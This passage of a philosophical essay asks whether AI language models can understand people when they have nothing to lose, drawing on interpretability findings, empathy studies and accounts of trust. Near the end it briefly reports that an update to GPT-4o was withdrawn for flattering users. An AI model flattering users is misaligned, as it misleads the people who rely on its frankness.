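Their main example of the conceptual level comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of it in other languages, and to photographs. Its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the pattern was affecting its answers.

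Some evidence for principled understanding comes from a sudden change that can occur during training. A network may do badly on new problems for a long time, apparently because it is only memorising examples, and then suddenly begin to solve them. Its internal workings usually become simpler at about the same time, as one would expect if it had replaced the memorised examples with a rule.

Beckmann and Queloz's levels also help classify the evidence on whether models understand people. The fear vector in Claude grew stronger when a user reported a dangerous dose of Tylenol, which looks like conceptual understanding of danger. GPT-4o failed to apply what it knew about a man choosing fruit to a man choosing films, which suggests that it lacked principled understanding of how wants and beliefs lead to actions. A model can therefore understand people in one way but not another, and we can say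 so without asking whether anything matters to it. Beckmann and Queloz add that models differ from people in using many mechanisms side by side, from rote recall to general rules, so a correct answer could come from any of them.

One objection is that a model has no concepts unless it can misapply them, and that nothing counts as a mistake for a machine that doesn't care. Beckmann and Queloz answer part of this objection with an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. Training keeps internal states that have useful effects, much as evolution kept hearts that pumped blood, and this gives the states a function. If the state for the Golden Gate Bridge responds fully to some other bridge, it has failed to do what training selected it for, and that is an error. But the error need not matter to the model, any more than a missing face mattered to Kismet. Haugeland's later view requires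 someone to care about the error, and nothing researchers have found inside a model meets that requirement.

Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that better evidence has not ended such disputes because researchers make different assumptions about what words like "understanding" mean, so they disagree about which evidence is relevant. The two warn against assuming that a model only predicts words just because developers trained it to do that. By the same reasoning, people would do nothing but reproduce, since evolution selected them for reproduction. Millière and Buckner also warn against treating high scores as proof of understanding, since a model can be right for the wrong reasons.

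As an extreme case, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead understands nothing, so perfect conversation is not enough for understanding. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not Blockheads, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Blockhead also does not support the argument from stakes. It lacks understanding because it looks up its replies, and it would still do so if it had a body that could burn. This is a reason to examine a system's mechanisms, as Beckmann and Queloz do, rather than its vulnerabilities.

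### The healthy doctor and the grief machine

Understanding a seriously ill person does not seem to require having been seriously ill. A doctor who never has been can still realise that a patient is frightened when he keeps asking about parking on the day of his operation, and sit down with him. Currie makes the same point about grief, remarking that one can imagine empathising with a grieving person without ever having grieved.

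Shared experience doesn't always help. Rachel Ruttan and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had overcome a hardship, such as bullying or unemployment, were harsher than others in judging someone who was failing to cope with the same hardship. Someone who has recovered from an illness may forget how bad it was, or assume that everyone experiences it as she did.

A defender of the constitutive claim will say that the doctor has been in pain and has waited for bad news, though never about a tumour, and that she could fall ill tomorrow. Smith required no more of the man whose brother was on the rack. But it is then unclear why waiting for an exam result should help her understand a man waiting for surgery. If it helps because the two experiences are alike, understanding comes in degrees, and she may have a little less of it than a colleague who has had the operation. If it helps because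 it taught her to take other people's troubles seriously, her understanding depends on her concern for the patient, and a doctor who had been ill but didn't care about patients should understand him less well than she does. The studies of psychopathy suggest that the difference would be small, at least when somebody asked the indifferent doctor a direct question.

A system could answer every question about grief correctly without ever having lost anyone. If a woman wrote that her father was still paying for her late mother's phone, the system might suggest that he may be calling it to hear his late wife's greeting, and that the woman should save a copy before she mentions the cost. If its advice led the father to lose the recording, the system would be no worse off.

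Many people would hesitate to say that this system fully understands grief, partly because it doesn't know what grief feels like. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and she seems to learn something when she first sees red. The system may lack this kind of knowledge, and its answers wouldn't reveal the gap. But people who have never felt pain also lack such knowledge, as does a healthy doctor listening to a patient describe his chemotherapy, and we still think they understand something. Mary's case is also about lacking an experience rather than having nothing to lose, so it supports the argument from stakes only if a being with no stakes can't feel grief.

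A retired grief counsellor who has become bored with the subject, and no longer minds whether he is right, still understands grief. So the system might also understand people even though it would not mind being mistaken, unlike a friend, who would lie awake over having given the woman bad advice and be more careful next time. Perhaps the counsellor understands grief only because he cared while he was learning, but the system also learned from people who cared.

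It is difficult to find a standard of understanding that the doctor meets and the system does not. Neither has had the patient's experience, and both can work out what the patient is going through and what would help, so those standards don't separate them. Fuchs distinguishes them most clearly, because the doctor shares a form of life with her patient and the system is not alive. He would still have to say what the doctor grasps by being alive that the system's answers lack. If they lack nothing, he needs a reason to call the difference one of understanding.

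### Whether anything could count against the claim

Refuting the constitutive claim takes an argument rather than a test score. The example of the doctor is a good argument against the version that requires the same experience. We also use the idea of understanding to explain things, such as why someone copes well with new situations. Showing that we can do this, and everything else we use the idea for, equally well without mentioning stakes would also undermine the claim. Beckmann and Queloz go some way towards showing this.

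A claim that no test can refute may still be more than a decision about how to use a word. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, though no chemist could discover this by examining the paper. The difference is where the note came from, which explains why a bank should honour one note and not the other. If the constitutive claim is like this, it should explain something besides accuracy, perhaps what people can expect from whoever advises them. Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* that the question of what AI systems understand comes up in judging whether they are safe to use, as well as how intelligent they are. Stakes would matter for judging safety if they affected whom people could rely on.

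Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, holds that someone has a practical understanding of what she can do in a situation only if she has the skills to achieve some aims there and is responsible for having them. In science, she must also deserve praise for developing them. A system that nobody could sensibly praise or blame would presumably fail the responsibility condition, whether or not it had feelings. But someone can have a skill without deserving credit for it, as when a musician who has perfect pitch by luck hears which note is flat.

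### Whether people can empathise with a machine

Currie argues that there is nothing to learn about ChatGPT comparable to what you learn about a friend when she says she is sorry about your mother. Currie asks whether people can empathise with ChatGPT, and considers three accounts of what that would involve. On one, empathy means responding to what someone feels, which is impossible here because ChatGPT has no emotions. On another, it means working out what someone believes, which is impossible because, in Currie's view, ChatGPT has no beliefs.

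Currie takes the remaining account from the philosopher L. A. Paul, and it is the most relevant to stakes. On this account, understanding someone requires grasping what she values in the particular way she values it. Currie's example is Sarah, an environmental activist who must decide whether to stay in her town on the Californian coast or leave to study law. To understand Sarah, one has to see what this beach and these neighbours mean to her, and why leaving would be both a loss and a gain, not just know that she values community and education. Currie concludes that nobody can understand ChatGPT in this way, because there is nothing it wants or would be sorry to leave.

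Her argument is more convincing about interests than about beliefs. She takes GPT-4's trouble with the faux pas test as evidence that it cannot judge which explanation of a rude remark is more likely, but it could when researchers asked it directly. Currie also accepts that people can empathise with characters in novels, whose goals readers can imagine. If readers can take up the point of view of Sarah, who does not exist, users should be able to do the same with the assistant a language model portrays, provided they remember it is a character. They would be wrong to think that their sympathy benefits the model.

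### The same reply from a person and from an AI

People may value sympathy from a chatbot less than sympathy from a person, whether or not the chatbot understands them. Matan Rubin and colleagues tested this in nine studies, published in 2025, with 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations from their own lives and received empathic replies written by a language model. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the replies and others that an AI had.

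Participants who thought a person had replied found the replies more empathic and supportive than those who thought an AI had, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the participant's feelings or caring about them. Some participants suspected, without prompting, that the supposed person had used AI to help, and they rated the reply lower. When people could choose who would respond to them emotionally, they consistently preferred a human.

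A model wrote the replies under both labels, so their quality can't account for the difference. The studies show what recipients value, but leave open whether the model understood them. If anything, they are evidence of good performance, because people thought well of the model's replies when they believed a person had written them. The effect was larger for expressions of feeling and care, which suggests that people more readily believe that a machine has understood them than that it cares what happens to them. Recipients seem to accept something like the argument from stakes more for affective empathy than for cognitive empathy.

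A reply's quality can outweigh people's reaction to learning that an AI wrote it. Yidan Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI. In experiments by Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues, readers preferred GPT-4's responses even when they knew which ones it had written, though these readers had not asked for comfort themselves.

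Some of the preference for human replies may be prejudice, and may fade as people get used to chatbots. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, had proposed a better explanation in 2023. Empathy takes effort, and people can't give it to everyone, so receiving it is a sign that one matters to the giver. A chatbot will write equally warm words to anyone who asks. If Perry is right, it is reasonable to prefer a person's reply to an identical one from a chatbot, because only the person's reply is a sign that the recipient matters to the writer. This also explains why people value a human reply less when they suspect that AI helped write it.

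Researchers could test the explanation by telling recipients that the person who replied was paid to answer 200 people that day. If the explanation is right, this should lower the ratings too. It would be harder to test whether people would value sympathy more from a machine with something to lose, because they would first have to believe it did.

### Stakes as a reason for trust

People also rely on one another partly because of what each stands to lose. The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that trusting someone means believing she has an interest in looking after our interests, often because she wants the relationship to continue. A doctor who promises to ring with a test result by Friday will be embarrassed if she forgets. She may lose the patient, and after a serious failure she may lose her licence. So the patient has some reason to count on her even if he knows nothing about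 her record.

Rousse, following Winograd and Fernando Flores, says that a promise is a way of shaping the future together, not a piece of information. Winograd and Flores designed a program called the Coordinator to encourage colleagues to state their commitments explicitly. A chatbot can also tell a patient that it will send a reminder on Friday, and the software may send it more punctually than any doctor would. But if the reminder doesn't come, it would be pointless for the patient to reproach the chatbot.

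This use of stakes has little to do with understanding. A con man understands his victims well and has plenty to lose, but they would be foolish to trust him. Stakes support trust only if they give someone a reason to do what the other person needs. Fear of a lawsuit leads some doctors to order tests their patients don't need, and a man afraid of losing a friend may not tell her that she drinks too much. An adviser with nothing to lose could in principle be franker, but OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, which shows that a machine can fail to be frank without being afraid.

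The stakes don't have to be the machine's own, either. In their reply to Morozov, which More Dark Than Shark also reproduces, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders blame distrust of AI on the companies that build it, which make decisions in secret and for their own benefit. They want governments and civic groups to develop models openly and answer to the public for them, which would not require any model to care about anything. A hospital that used the grief system to advise bereaved families could lose money and its reputation if the advice did harm. The hospital would therefore have a reason to check the advice, but the system would not, so somebody at the hospital would have to read enough of the answers to notice when one was wrong.
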